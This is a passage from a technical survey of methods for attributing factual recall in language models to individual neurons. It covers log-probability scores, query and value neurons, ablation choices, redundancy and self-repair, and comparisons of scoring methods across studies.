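In the last row, a neuron raises the answer's logit and still lowers its probability, because it raises a competitor's logit by more.

Yu and Ananiadou therefore score a neuron by the change in the last column. Let $r$ be the residual stream just before the MLP layer adds its output. For "Dublin", the score is

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i = \log p(\text{Dublin} \mid r + a_i v_i) - \log p(\text{Dublin} \mid r).$$

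Both probabilities come from applying the unembedding matrix and softmax at the neuron's own layer, as if the model ended there. In the example with two cities, where the logits start equal, B scores 0.57, C scores −1.01, and A and D score 0. C's score is larger in magnitude than B's, even though removing B lowers the log probability by 1.23 and removing C raises it by only 0.35. This happens because the formula adds each neuron to the layer's input, whereas removal subtracts it from the layer's complete output.

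Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, derive an approximation that makes the score easier to interpret. With $w_t$ as the unembedding vector of token $t$ and $w_D$ as that of "Dublin",

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i \approx a_i\, v_i \cdot \Big(w_D - \sum_t p(t \mid r)\, w_t\Big).$$

The approximation is the neuron's addition to Dublin's logit minus its average addition across all tokens' logits, where the average weights each token by its current probability. It equals gradient times activation with every later layer deleted. Computing the exact score for one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 500 million multiplications, because it needs a logit for each of 128,000 tokens. Once the weighted average is available for a layer, the approximation takes about 4,000. It works best for small additions. In the four-token example, it gives 1.94 for the second row, where the exact score is 1.81, and 3.87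 for the fourth, where the exact score is 3.00.

### Why use the logarithm

Scoring neurons by the increase in the answer's probability, rather than in its log probability, gives higher scores to neurons in the deepest layers. A neuron that doubles the probability from 0.001 to 0.002 adds only 0.001, while one that acts later and raises it from 0.50 to 0.60 adds a hundred times as much. On the log scale, the first neuron scores higher, with an increase of 0.69 compared with 0.18 for the second.

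In Llama-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the plain increase selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, while the log version selected them from layers 17 to 31. To explain the difference, Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the vector that enters the first layer to the vector that leaves the last. The log probability of the answer rose steadily over the first 40 steps, while the plain probability rose steadily over the last 20. The vectors inside a model don't follow a straight line between those two, so this illustrates the plain increase's bias toward late layers without measuring it exactly. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that the log curve flattens near the end, which may make the log version undervalue the deepest layers.

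Another difficulty is that the unembedding matrix may not yet be able to decode the residual stream in early layers. If $p(\text{Dublin} \mid r)$ is close to meaningless in layer 3, a change in it is also close to meaningless. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers 18 and 22 for their tests on Llama-3.1-8B because the residual stream aligns best with the unembedding matrix in the middle and late layers.

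Yu and Ananiadou also wanted scores that roughly add up, so that they could compare neurons with whole layers. This works fairly well. On questions about capitals, Llama-7B's MLP layers have a total score of 4.3 when scored as layers and 5.1 when scored neuron by neuron. The top 100 neurons add up to 6.3, more than the total for all neurons, because negative scores cancel most of the positive ones. The positive scores total 77.6, so the top 100 contribute only about 8 percent of the support for the answer.

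### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons with the highest scores value neurons, because they promote the answer directly. Something must activate them, and the arithmetic of a neuron suggests how to find out what. In the simple design, value neuron $j$ has an activation that depends on $k_j \cdot x$, where $k_j$ is its input vector. The residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so this product splits into one term for each earlier neuron. Leaving aside the rescaling, the term for neuron $q$ is

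$$a_q\, v_q \cdot k_j.$$

A neuron with a large term helps to activate the value neuron, and Yu and Ananiadou call such a neuron a query neuron. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) applies both scores to gender bias and sums these terms over all the selected value neurons.

The method treats attention heads similarly. Each head contains units that have an input vector and an output vector, and Yu and Ananiadou call these units attention neurons. They found that neurons in shallow and middle MLP layers activate attention neurons in the middle and deep layers, which then activate value neurons in the deep MLP layers. The search for query neurons covers every token of the prompt, so it can find a neuron that is active at "Ireland".

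The team then set the selected neurons to zero, choosing a new set for every sentence:

| Neurons set to zero | Fall in the answer's probability, GPT2-large | Fall in the answer's probability, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 value neurons (100 MLP, 200 attention) | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 query neurons (MLP) | 95% | 95% |

These are relative falls. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered the probability by about 1 percent or less. The result for value neurons is expected if the score works. The result for query neurons is more informative, because most of them have projections unrelated to the answer and a search for promoted tokens would have missed them.

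Random neurons are a weak control because many of them are barely active. The team didn't report whether zeroing the query neurons also spoiled unrelated predictions, as it might if they were always-on neurons. This seems unlikely in Llama-7B, where only one neuron was among the top 300 query neurons in more than half of the sentences about capitals. GPT2-large had 51 such neurons, so general damage is more likely there.

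The query score is also cruder for gated neurons, because a large inner product with one input vector has little effect if the gate stays closed. *Neural Incompatibility* (2025) uses the log-probability increase to choose what knowledge to move between models of different sizes. It pairs each output vector with $u_i$ and leaves out the gate.

### Neurons that act through later layers

The log-probability increase is a reasonably accurate estimate of a neuron's direct effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared projections of neurons in a late MLP layer with interventions on the direct path from those neurons to the output, and the results differed only in size. But removing a neuron also measures its indirect effects, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls the direct and indirect effects together the total effect.

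Direct and total effects can differ greatly. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined the 45 attention heads and MLP layers with the largest direct effects in the model Chinchilla. Their total effects correlated "only somewhat" with their direct effects. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while one attention head had a large total effect that came mostly from its influence on other heads.

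The direct effect of a neuron at an earlier token is always zero, because its output at "Ireland" can reach the last token only through attention. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied a similar case in the 16-layer Pythia-1B. To predict the right verb form after "The key to the cabinet", the model needs the information that "key" is singular. They used relevance patching to rank neurons at the subject and tested the top ones by intervention. Eighteen neurons and one attention head were enough to capture the main route by which the information reaches the verb. A score that adds each neuron's output at "key" directly to the verb's logits would calculate an effect that doesn't exist.

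The two kinds of score differ on neuron D. When D works by activating B, its gradient score rises from 0 to 0.47, but its log-probability increase stays at 0. The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in the first few layers of Qwen2.5-7B would probably also score low on log-probability increase, for the same reason.

The neurons that Arora and colleagues found for their question about Dallas form a similar chain. They include neurons for Dallas in layers 0 and 5, neurons for Texas in layers 6 and 21, and neurons that promote "Austin" in layers 30 and 31. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. A direct score would rank the neurons in the last two layers higher and could easily miss the Texas neurons.

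Projection can also mislead us about what such a neuron does. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) argues that when a component works mainly through later components, projecting its output captures a side effect and produces an illusory interpretation. If the tokens D promoted most were "whiskey" and "rugby", we might think it represented Irish culture, even though its main role was to activate B. The paper's remedy is to multiply the output by the later component's matrices before multiplying by the unembedding matrix.

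Query scores cover part of what the direct score leaves out, but only along the path the researcher chose. Each link in a longer chain requires another round of inner products. A gradient covers all the paths at once, but it combines them into a single number that doesn't show which path matters.

### Choosing layers to edit

ACE applies both scores to knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Edits often fail when a question requires several facts. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an edit changes an athlete's sport from basketball to football. When asked which country his sport originated in, the model should then answer Italy instead of the United States.

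Yang and colleagues add up the log-probability increases within each layer to find the value layers, and use inner products to find the query layers. They then apply an existing editing method to the MLP output matrices of both groups, so the edits change whole layers even though the scores are for neurons. They test this with two editing methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, on questions from MQuAKE-3K, a collection of edits with multi-step questions.

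| Editing method | Accuracy, GPT-J | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 37.0% | 20.8% |
| ACE with PMET | 46.5% | 58.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| ACE with AlphaEdit | 49.2% | 61.5% |

The paper's main claim is a gain of 37 percentage points over PMET on Qwen3-8B. AlphaEdit is a much stronger baseline for that model, and the gain over it is still large, at 16 points. The number of edited layers doesn't explain the improvement, since ACE also did better than PMET when both edited seven layers of GPT-J. But Yang and colleagues don't compare their layers with randomly chosen ones or with layers chosen by another score, so the improvement may come from editing at more than one depth. They also list GPT-J's query layers as 16 to 18 in the analysis but 3 to 8 in the experimental settings. That makes it hard to credit the scores with finding the right layers.

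A smaller experiment is better evidence for the mechanism. Yang and colleagues disabled the top 100 query neurons in layer 16 or layer 18 of GPT-J, which lowered performance on two-step questions by 46 and 62 percent respectively. The number of active value neurons fell from 77 to 17 in layers 17 to 19, but by only 12 elsewhere. This is what should happen if query neurons activate value neurons, though they report no random control for this test.

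Yang and colleagues also examined the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" in Qwen3-8B. Removing 27 neurons whose most promoted tokens included the correct answer cut accuracy to 3.2 percent over 1,000 samples. Removing 27 other neurons with high scores but no such tokens left it at 59.4 percent. The tokens a neuron promotes may therefore carry information that its score doesn't, but the two groups may also have had different scores, which could explain some of the gap. The strongest neuron they list scores 1.15 and promotes "basketball", while the next scores 0.47 and promotes unrelated tokens such as "fire".

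### Scoring neurons for a concept

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for the neurons behind a broad concept, such as hate speech, instead of a single answer. They averaged GPT2-large's final-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful sentences and fed the average into the model as if it were an input token. To score each neuron, they subtracted its contribution from its layer's output, projected the remainder directly onto the vocabulary, and summed the absolute changes in log probability over a list of words that represent the concept.

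This requires one pass over the neurons instead of one for every example. But it still measures only direct effects, and taking absolute values puts neurons that suppress hateful words on the same list as neurons that promote them. It also gives the model a final-layer vector as a token, which never happens in normal use.

Kavuri and colleagues switched off the ten highest-scoring neurons, which reduced the average probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences to about 0.000005. It remained at 0.10 when they instead chose neurons from single sentences by log-probability increase. They take the larger drop as evidence that their neurons represent hate speech. I would expect a more selective result if that were true. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would give the correct one a probability of 0.00002. A model that does worse than that is probably damaged more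 generally, and they didn't test it on ordinary text.

Their experiment on gender subtracts the total change for words such as "she" and "mother" from the total for words such as "he" and "father", or the reverse. Switching off the top neuron for female words cut the model's accuracy at identifying women in short biographies from 95 to 14 percent, while accuracy for men stayed near 98 percent. One neuron can evidently change which set of words the model favours. However, the stable accuracy for men is weak evidence that the rest of the model still works, because the test only compares the total probabilities of the two sets, and weakening the female words automatically favours the male ones.

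## Selecting neurons for a set of facts and testing them by intervention

Each score ranks neurons for one prompt and one answer. To link neurons to a fact, or to a set of facts such as the world's capitals, researchers have to merge the rankings from many prompts into one short list. They then change the listed neurons' activations to see whether the answers change. How they merge the rankings and change the activations can affect the result as much as which score they use.

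### From many rankings to one list

Dai and colleagues assumed that paraphrases of a fact share the neurons that express it but not the neurons that respond to wording. For each paraphrase, they listed the neurons that passed their threshold of a fifth of the top score. They then kept the neurons that appeared on more than 70 percent of a fact's lists, or at least seven lists out of nine.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" started with a threshold of 70 percent for each relation, then raised or lowered it in steps of 5 percentage points until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The resulting average of 4.13 neurons per fact mostly reflects that target range. It isn't evidence that BERT uses about four neurons for a fact, since a higher target would have produced longer lists from the same scores. The final threshold for each relation would be more informative.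 A relation that still has four neurons per fact at 90 percent has much more stable rankings than one whose threshold has to drop to 20 percent.

The filter also can't remove neurons that respond to something all the paraphrases have in common. Every paraphrase mentions Ireland and asks for a capital, so a neuron for Irish topics or for capitals in general passes. Dai and colleagues found that two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, almost a third of a typical list, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some pairs with the same relation also have the same answer, such as two countries whose continent is Asia, which may explain part of the overlap.

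### Removing always-on neurons

Always-on neurons pass the paraphrase filter too, because a neuron that ranks high on every prompt also ranks high on every paraphrase. When Dai and colleagues applied the same filter to activation magnitudes instead of attribution scores, two facts with different relations shared an average of 1.92 neurons, almost half of each list.

To find and remove such neurons, Shilov and colleagues scored the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts by the absolute value of gradient times activation and recorded the top five in each layer for each prompt. They classed a neuron as always-on if it was in the top five on more than 20 percent of prompts. A random neuron would be in the top five on about 0.035 percent of prompts, so this threshold is demanding, and they removed only 17 neurons.

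The rule depends on a varied set of prompts. If every prompt asked for a capital, a neuron for capitals would exceed 20 percent and the rule would delete it. Shilov and colleagues mixed educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematics, so a neuron had to matter across many subjects to be removed. The rule is lenient, since a neuron in the top five on 10 percent of such prompts would stay on the list even though it can hardly be specific to Ireland. Control questions, like those Yamamoto and colleagues used, can catch some of these neurons.

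### Facts whose paraphrases share few neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, challenged the assumption behind the paraphrase filter. They took 27,610 facts from ParaRel, found the knowledge neurons for each paraphrase separately, and calculated a consistency score for each fact:

$$C = \frac{\text{number of neurons on at least two paraphrases' lists}}{\text{number of neurons on at least one list}}.$$

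They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. They repeated the search with three attribution methods, including Dai and colleagues' original one.

| Model | Inconsistent facts, original method | Inconsistent facts, all three methods agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 84% | 77% |

Even the consistent facts had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.21 with the original method. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are forms of integrated gradients and may have the same weaknesses.

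A fact can also have stable neurons despite a low score. Suppose each of nine paraphrases has a list of five neurons, two that appear in every list and three that appear only in that one. The lists contain 29 different neurons, so the score is 2/29, or 0.07, and the fact counts as inconsistent. The paraphrase filter would still correctly find the two stable neurons.

The second part of the evidence is harder to explain away. Chen and colleagues erased neurons by setting their MLP weights to zero and scored how well the erasure worked on the original wording, whether it carried over to paraphrases, and whether it left unrelated facts alone. Higher scores are better. These are the results for inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B:

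| Neurons erased | Original wording | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high, stable scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons found for one wording of a fact should also affect other wordings that depend on those neurons. This happened for consistent facts, with scores of 0.28 on the original wording and 0.30 on paraphrases. Erasing every neuron found for any wording also affected the paraphrases of inconsistent facts, but it badly damaged the model.

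Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called query localization, in which the neurons that a search finds belong to a particular wording of the question rather than to the fact, and attention selects which neurons respond. To test the role of attention, they weakened the attention scores at the positions that received the most attention. The knowledge neurons for that wording became much less active, while those for other wordings barely changed. This shows that the neurons depend on attention, but not that attention selects between sets of neurons, because a neuron that responds to information about Ireland will become less active whenever that information doesn't reach it.

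The last row of the table comes from the paper's own improved method, which multiplies a neuron's mean score across paraphrases by 0.7 and subtracts 0.3 times its standard deviation. Erasing the neurons it selected worked almost as well on paraphrases as on the original wording, and did little damage elsewhere. I think this result counts against the strongest version of the paper's conclusion, because a method that favors stable scores would find nothing useful if paraphrases of inconsistent facts had no neurons in common. Paraphrases of many of these facts probably do share some neurons, which fall below the threshold on individual prompts and show up only when scores are averaged.

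### Choosing a replacement value

The usual way to test a list of selected neurons is to replace their activations and see what happens to the answer. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average over some set of texts, or its value on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider the average only slightly more principled. Han and colleagues say that zeros can put the model in an unusual state, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that averages can do the same.

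Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend taking replacement values from another prompt, because the choice of prompt controls which information changes. For "The Colosseum is in", values from "The Louvre is in" help find components that handle the landmark, while values from an Italian translation help find components that handle the language. Neither choice will find a component that does the same thing on the original and replacement prompts, like neuron C earlier.

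Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three replacements on one scale. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the prompt of interest, $a'$ its activation on the contrasting prompt, $m$ the midpoint between them and $v$ the replacement value. The dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the value from the contrasting prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the Irish prompt and 3 on the Japanese one. Setting it to zero on the Irish prompt is a dose of −4, far beyond the Japanese value. Setting it to zero on the Japanese prompt is a dose of +4, which moves it further from its Irish value. So setting the neuron to zero could lower the model's score for "Dublin" relative to "Tokyo" on the Irish prompt and raise its score for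 "Tokyo" relative to "Dublin" on the Japanese one. Replacing activations with average values works better overall, but it still gives large doses to neurons whose activations on the two prompts are close together.

A researcher can also amplify neurons. Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, while doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. In the example with two cities, doubling neuron B's activation raises Dublin's probability from 0.62 to 0.92, while doubling C's lowers it to 0.27. Amplification shows whether a neuron raises or lowers an answer's probability, but not how much the model's current answer depends on it. Multiplying also has no effect on an activation of zero, and a large enough multiple can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

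### Necessity and sufficiency

Replacing a neuron's activation on the Irish prompt tests whether the neuron is necessary, meaning that the answer suffers without it. The reverse experiment runs the model on another prompt, such as the Japanese one, and inserts the neuron's activation from the Irish prompt. If "Dublin" appears, the neuron was sufficient to bring the answer back in that setting. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Two neurons show why:

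| Test on one of the two neurons | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace its value on the Irish prompt | No effect | "Dublin" disappears |
| Insert its Irish value on the Japanese prompt | "Dublin" appears | No effect |

A search that discards neurons one at a time can make this worse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the case where both neurons are needed and the search inserts values. Inserting the first neuron's value has no effect, so the search discards that neuron but leaves the value in place. Inserting the second neuron's value then restores the answer, so the search keeps only the second neuron. The same thing happens when either neuron is enough and the search removes values. In both cases, the result depends on which neuron the search tests first.

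A positive sufficiency test can also overstate the role of the last step in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and promotes the answer. Inserting that neuron's activation alone restores "Prize", because the activation already reflects the information the head moved. The head is still necessary for the model to answer the original prompt.

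Shilov and colleagues used a different test of sufficiency. They kept a group of neurons and set the other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero, except for the always-on ones. To compare the predictions before and after, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the original and new probabilities of token $t$. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. A group counted as sufficient if the divergence stayed at or below 0.2, and as necessary if removing the group raised it to at least 0.7. They also required a divergence of at least 0.7 when they removed the group together with the other neurons in its layers. Without this last condition, any group would look sufficient in layers that hardly matter for the prompt.

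"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here. One group consists of the six neurons for vowels after "an", each in a different layer. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053, but the model's other 26 layers and all of its attention were still working. The result shows that this choice doesn't need the rest of those six MLP layers, but it doesn't show that the six neurons are enough on their own.

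### Controls

Any change to a model has some effect, so a test needs a control. The simplest is to remove the same number of random neurons, as Shilov and colleagues did for "an". This rules out the possibility that removing any six neurons would do the same damage, but it is a weak control.

As a stricter control, Shilov and colleagues also shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved each group's size and layers and how often each neuron appeared. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled groups passed all the tests on 2.9 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent for the real groups. The real groups therefore contain information that the shuffled ones lack, but a fair number of passes don't require the right combination of neurons.

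Neither control shows that an effect is specific to a fact. To test that, researchers measure the intervention's effect on other facts. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, divided the average change in the probability of the target fact by the average change for an unrelated one. They calculated this ratio for suppression and for amplification and added the two. With Dai and colleagues' method and English prompts, the total was 3.9 in a multilingual version of BERT and 5.2 in a multilingual GPT model, so the average ratio per operation was about 2 and 2.6 respectively. The target fact changed more, but the effect on unrelated facts was still substantial.

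Even this control could be stricter, because the unrelated fact always had a different relation. A neuron that promotes every capital city would pass if the capital of Ireland were compared with someone's native language. The capital of France would be a much better comparison.

### Neurons that can replace one another

Removing any one of the six neurons for "an" does almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues tested how far the six can replace one another. On 100 prompts, they set all the other MLP neurons in the group's six layers to zero, except the always-on ones, and tested all 64 combinations of the six.

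| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 reduces the divergence by 3.88 alone, but by at most 0.01 when the other five are present. Both measurements are correct. Removing neurons one at a time from the full group would therefore miss this neuron, even though it produces most of the group's reduction by itself.

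Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. They used prompts on which the group had already passed the necessity and sufficiency tests, so the pattern may be less clear on other prompts. It also doesn't hold for every group. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

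They found the group because its neurons appeared together among the top five in their layers more often than their individual frequencies would predict. This is a useful way to choose neurons to remove together, since testing every possible combination is infeasible.

In a 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in factual recall. They defined degenerate knowledge neurons as a set in which suppressing some of the neurons hardly lowers the answer's probability, but suppressing all of them lowers it a lot. In biology, "degenerate" describes different parts that can do the same job. The neurons need not be exact duplicates, because each may also contribute to other facts. Checking every subset of a long list would take too long, so the team considered only pairs. They first found the knowledge neurons that had little effect when suppressed alone, then suppressed these two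 at a time.

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on those pairs. In its tests on GPT-2, suppressing all the neurons that the earlier method selected lowered the answer's probability by only 0.9 percent, so they had little effect even together. The paper's new method builds larger groups from the connections between neurons. For facts with two groups, suppressing one group lowered the probability by 7.9 percent on average, and suppressing both lowered it by 53 percent. That is more than three times the sum of the separate effects, so the larger drop can't be explained only by the number of neurons suppressed.

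However, this pattern can occur without each group holding its own copy of the fact. The pair of substitutes in the section on gradients behaved the same way only because the probability curve is flat near the top. Measuring the change in logits as well as in probability would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Self-repair by later layers

In the examples so far, the substitutes were already contributing before the removal. Later parts of a model can also change what they do in response to a removal, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* measured this on 1,209 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, by replacing the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When the experiment disrupted an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score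 of the leading candidate, also lowered it less. When the disrupted layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 2 to Dublin's logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

The study concerns whole layers, so it doesn't show that the model compensates to the same degree for one neuron. But it is a good reason not to treat a small effect from removing a component as proof that the component is unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about this compensation, since the remaining 30 percent is usually large enough to notice. That may be true of a layer, but 30 percent of a single neuron's contribution could easily be too small to detect.

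Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the scores described so far cannot find some backups. For example, a neuron might be inactive on the Irish prompt but promote "Dublin" if B were removed. Its activation is zero, its gradient can also be zero, and removing it changes nothing. An irrelevant neuron can have the same values. The only way to tell the two apart is to remove B and measure again.

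Their method finds backup components by ranking components according to how much their removal effect grows after the main components are removed. They tested it on attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Removing the three main heads lowered the logit gap between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensated. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.94 at identifying those backups, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking based on the intact model. The same procedure should work for neurons, although this task involves copying a name rather than recalling a fact.

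Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that what looks like repair comes from components that were already opposing the answer, and that oppose it less when the signal they respond to weakens. In the example with two cities, suppose C, which promotes London, is active only because B is. Removing B then silences C as well, so Dublin's probability falls from 0.62 to 0.50 instead of to 0.18. The logit gap falls by only a quarter of the expected amount, without any backup switching on.

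To test the idea, they asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. They gradually moved these neurons from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement and tracked 81 later components. Of these, 68 changed roughly in proportion to how far the main neurons were moved, whereas a backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Of the 68, 52 worked against the main neurons. The alignment between a main neuron's output vector and a later component's input also predicted how strongly the two were linked, but not in which direction. Yu and Ananiadou use much the same quantity to find query neurons, so researchers could use it to choose which later components to check.

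This is good evidence against sudden switching in that task, but the team had selected components whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth, so the balance between opposing and supporting components may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small's task with names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the answer. Some heads may therefore still be dormant backups of the kind Gong and colleagues describe.

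Some behaviours may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to process whether something is alive, removed them and ran the same search again. The second search found almost no other connections that could take over. It could still have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections.

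## Direct comparisons of the scores

Researchers also use interventions to compare scores. They remove the same number of top-ranked neurons for each score and measure which removal damages the model's answer most. In most of these comparisons, scores that take the answer into account do much better than activation magnitude. However, several of the best-performing scores are themselves estimates of the effect of removal, so some researchers have also run tests in which they know the right neurons in advance.

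### Activation against integrated gradients in BERT

The earliest evidence comes from BERT-base, an older model. Dai and colleagues ran their procedure for finding knowledge neurons twice, scoring each neuron once by integrated gradients and once by its activation. Both versions used the same paraphrase filter and kept about four neurons per fact, so the number of neurons can't explain the difference in results.

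| | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the answer's probability after zeroing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability after doubling | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Zeroing the neurons chosen by integrated gradients lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their activations raised it, as expected of neurons that support the answer. Zeroing or doubling the most active neurons lowered the probability slightly in both cases, which looks more like a mild disturbance than the loss of support. For the relation between a product and its developer, zeroing these neurons even made the correct answer more likely.

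The team also checked when the chosen neurons are active. For each fact, they used a search engine to collect texts that name both the subject and the answer (210,217 in total) and texts that name the subject but not necessarily the answer (266,020). They hid the answer in the first kind and random words in the second, and added a set of random prompts.

| Average activation on | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
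|---|---|---|
| Texts with the subject and the answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Texts collected for the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random prompts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons chosen by activation were only about 10 percent more active on texts about the fact than on random prompts, so many of them are probably always-on neurons. The other group was close to inactive except on texts about the fact, and even on those texts its average activation was a fifth of that of the neurons chosen by activation. Ranking by magnitude would tend to place these neurons low.

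The two neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but −0.30 on one about enjoying the "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city. Both sentences name the city and the country, so the neurons seem to respond to the relation as well as the names. But they may not be specific to Ireland. The blank is always where the answer belongs in texts that state the relation, but it can be anywhere in texts that only mention both names, so a neuron that responds to any blank where a capital belongs could show the same pattern.

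### Eight scores on the same questions

A second comparison, also on older models, covered more scores. For each of their TriviaQA sentences, Yu and Ananiadou used each of eight scores to choose ten MLP neurons in GPT2-large or Llama-7B. They then set the weights of each set of ten neurons to zero and ran the model again.

| Score used to choose ten neurons | Answer's probability, GPT2-large | Answer's probability, Llama-7B |
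|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Log-probability increase | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Probability increase | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Answer's log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Activation magnitude divided by the answer's rank in the projection | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Answer's rank in the projection | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation magnitude times length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
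| Activation magnitude | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The last three scores do not depend on the answer, and removing the neurons that scored highest on them never lowered the answer's probability by more than 0.2 percentage points. In GPT2-large, removing the ten most active neurons raised the probability from 7.1 to 8.6 percent. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that very active neurons may promote words that compete with the answer, as neuron C does in the example with two cities.

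Ranking by magnitude is less clearly harmful in Llama-7B than in GPT2-large. In GPT2-large, removing the most active neurons raised both the average probability and the average log probability of the answer. In Llama-7B, it raised the average probability but lowered the average log probability from −2.24 to −2.35, so the answer must have become much less likely on some sentences.

Activation magnitude is still useful when combined with a measure that connects the neuron to the answer. In Llama-7B, intervening on neurons ranked by how strongly their output vectors promote the answer, without using activations, lowered the answer's probability only to 18.1 percent. Ranking neurons by activation magnitude divided by that first rank lowered it to 13.0 percent. The combined score may do worse than the log-probability increase partly because it ignores the activation's sign, which matters in a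 gated model like Llama.

The top three scores differ so little that another set of questions might reorder them. Yu and Ananiadou also left out gradient scores, since they compared only scores that they could compute from one forward pass or from the weights. Their comparison is strong evidence that a score should use the answer, but it can't show whether the score should do so through a projection or a gradient.

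Integrated gradients doesn't always beat random choice. In *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) fine-tuned three models of 125 to 560 million parameters on three classification tasks and zeroed 100 neurons per prediction. On fact-checking, zeroing the neurons chosen by integrated gradients changed 32 percent of predictions in OPT-125m and 31 percent in BLOOM-560m, while zeroing random neurons changed fewer than 1 percent. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, zeroing the chosen neurons changed about 5 percent of predictions in both models. In the other five combinations of model and task, it changed fewer than 0.5 percent, about as many as zeroing random neurons did.

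Those five results may reflect the tasks more than the score. When the team kept a single random MLP neuron and zeroed all the others, the models still made 65 to 89 percent of their original predictions. No score can do well on a removal test if the model's predictions hardly depend on the neurons being ranked. Counting changed predictions also misses cases where the original prediction becomes less probable but remains the top option.

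### Coverage in Llama-3.1-8B

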